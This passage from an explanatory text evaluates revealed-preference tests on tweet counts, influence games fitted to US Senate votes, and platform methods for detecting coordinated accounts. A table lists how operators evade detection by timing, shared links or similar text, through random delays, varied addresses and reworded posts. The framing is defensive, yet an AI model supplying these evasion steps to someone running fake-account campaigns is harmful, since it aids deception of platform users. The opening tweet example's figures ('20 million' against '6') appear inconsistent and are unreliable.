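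Both results may come from the units. Suppose one day has 20,000 Sony tweets, 5,000 PlayStation tweets, 30,000 Microsoft tweets and 40,000 Xbox tweets, and another has 31,000 Microsoft tweets and 10,000 Xbox tweets. At the first day's "prices", the 1,000 extra Microsoft tweets would raise the action's total price by 20 million, while the 30,000 fewer Xbox tweets would lower it by 6. Which day's action has the higher total price therefore depends only on the number of Microsoft tweets. The revealed preferences then rank the days by that number, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

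With raw counts, almost any record would therefore pass. The record also passed when Krishnamurthy and Hoiles replaced the Xbox count, or both counts, with one divided by the count, as we would expect if the first part of the signal dominates. The preference for "Microsoft" has the same explanation. As in Ontario, the recovered rate of exchange is only a ratio of prices, and the number of Sony tweets is always larger than one divided by the number of PlayStation tweets. Rescaling the counts could change this, so an analyst should check by shuffling the actions among the days. If nearly all the shuffled records pass, the original pass is weak evidence.

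The signal was not external either, since news such as Sony's February 2013 announcement of the PlayStation 4 can prompt people to tweet about all four names at once.

### Influence in voting records

Votes are a cleaner record of behaviour than word counts because each senator visibly chooses yes or no. Honorio and Ortiz fitted linear influence games, in which each player responds to a weighted sum of the others' actions, to roll-call votes in the US Senate. From 1989 to 2010, the estimated influence was stronger within parties than between them, and influence between parties declined. In one graph of the 110th Congress (2007–2009), Republicans were more tightly connected than Democrats.

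The researchers tested the models' predictions on votes not used for fitting. They took 20 senators from each of three sessions, with 215 to 613 votes per session. The games predicted these votes better than Ising models, which describe who tends to vote with whom but contain no payoffs. In a separate four-player simulation, the games did better when the data came from equilibrium play, and Ising models did considerably better when the data came from other behaviour. The Senate result is therefore some evidence for the games, although the true process may be neither.

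Good predictions do not show that senators influence each other. Members of a party share beliefs and face the same party discipline, so similarity could explain the pattern just as well, as it could for the football fans earlier.

Honorio and Ortiz write that such models are "impossible to validate" and offer anecdotal evidence instead. For example, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, John McCain and Joe Biden had few outgoing ties in the graph of the 110th Congress. The researchers suggest that all four were busy running for president and left daily business to colleagues.

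Another possible explanation is that they counted abstentions as votes against. If that included absences, a senator who was away campaigning would seem to vote no on everything, whatever colleagues did. This would also explain why Clinton and McCain were among the five senators least open to influence in the session that began in January 2008. The estimates are also not easy to reconcile with each other. Clinton had few outgoing ties in the graph, but a ranking for that session put her among the five most directly influential senators.

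Irfan and Ortiz (2014) used these games to look for the most influential people in a network. Irfan (2013), in *Causal Strategic Inference in Social and Economic Networks*, asked whether a small coalition of senators could prevent filibusters, the long debates that block a vote. According to Ghoshal and Honorio, the method found such a coalition, whose votes left every other senator with only one possible choice.

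Even so, the others might not follow if the coalition changed its votes. In the earlier game in which player 2 copies player 1 and player 3 copies player 2, player 3's vote is enough to work out everyone else's. But nobody copies player 3, so paying player 3 to vote differently would change no other vote. A platform that used such a method to find the leader of a group of accounts could pick a follower instead.

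Ghoshal and Honorio report the one check against outside knowledge, in which Garg and Jaakkola (2016) fitted a related game to US Supreme Court data and recovered the justices' known ideologies. This supports using the model to find who thinks alike. To check its estimates of influence, researchers would need to know what happened when one justice's vote changed for a reason that did not affect the others.

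### Timing and shared content

Platforms and researchers can also look for coordination directly, without asking whether anyone is maximising a payoff. A typical method links two accounts whenever they post the same web address within a short time of each other. It then keeps the pairs that do so more often than expected by chance, and looks for clusters of linked accounts.

Suppose 10,000 accounts each post the same three links at random times over a day. About 69,000 of the 50 million pairs of accounts will post any given link within a minute of each other by chance. But the expected number of pairs that do so for all three links is 0.13, so even one such pair would be suspicious.

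The calculation changes if the users share a signal. If a news alert prompts everyone to post each link within the same hour, about 1,800 pairs will match on all three. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing accounts with others that saw the same alert, or by relying on links that few people would find independently.

Near-identical posts from many accounts are suspicious if the wording is unusual, but a charity or political party may have asked its supporters to post a slogan. An operator can also reword each post automatically to avoid a match.

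| Method | What makes accounts suspect | Innocent explanation | How an operator can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | They repeatedly post within moments of each other | They follow the same news source | Add random delays |
| Shared links | They post the same obscure links | They have the same interests | Use different addresses for the same page |
| Similar text | They post nearly the same words | A campaign supplied the wording | Reword each post |
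| Group test with decoys | Their responses fit an equilibrium | At least one of them has consistent habits | Respond to possible decoys at random |

The timing method starts from the hypothesis that accounts act independently, so the analyst can directly limit how often it flags independent users. The group test starts from the opposite hypothesis, and independent users with consistent preferences pass it. Using it as a first search through millions of accounts would therefore mostly add false flags.

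The group test could be more useful as a second step. Suppose timing and content have narrowed the search to 100 groups, half of them malicious. With the simulation's error rates, about 76% of the groups that pass the test would be malicious, compared with 7% of those that fail. A failure would then be a good reason to give a group lower priority. But these error rates may not hold for groups chosen this way, because the innocent ones are likely to be fans, activists or colleagues with similar habits, who would pass more often than random users.

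The decoys may be more useful than the equilibrium test. As a decoy, a platform could show a unique link to only one randomly chosen account. If a second account with no visible connection to the first then posted the link, the two would probably share a private channel or an operator. This experiment requires no assumptions about payoffs, and it identifies particular accounts. However, it would miss accounts that ignore the link, and two accounts with a private channel may just belong to friends.

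Equilibrium methods could also help spot an account that has changed hands. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles describe a test for whether a player's payoff changed on some date, with one payoff fitting the actions recorded before that date and a slightly different one fitting those recorded afterwards. A stolen account might produce such a record, but so might a user who has found a new hobby, so the platform would still need other evidence, such as a log-in from an unfamiliar device.
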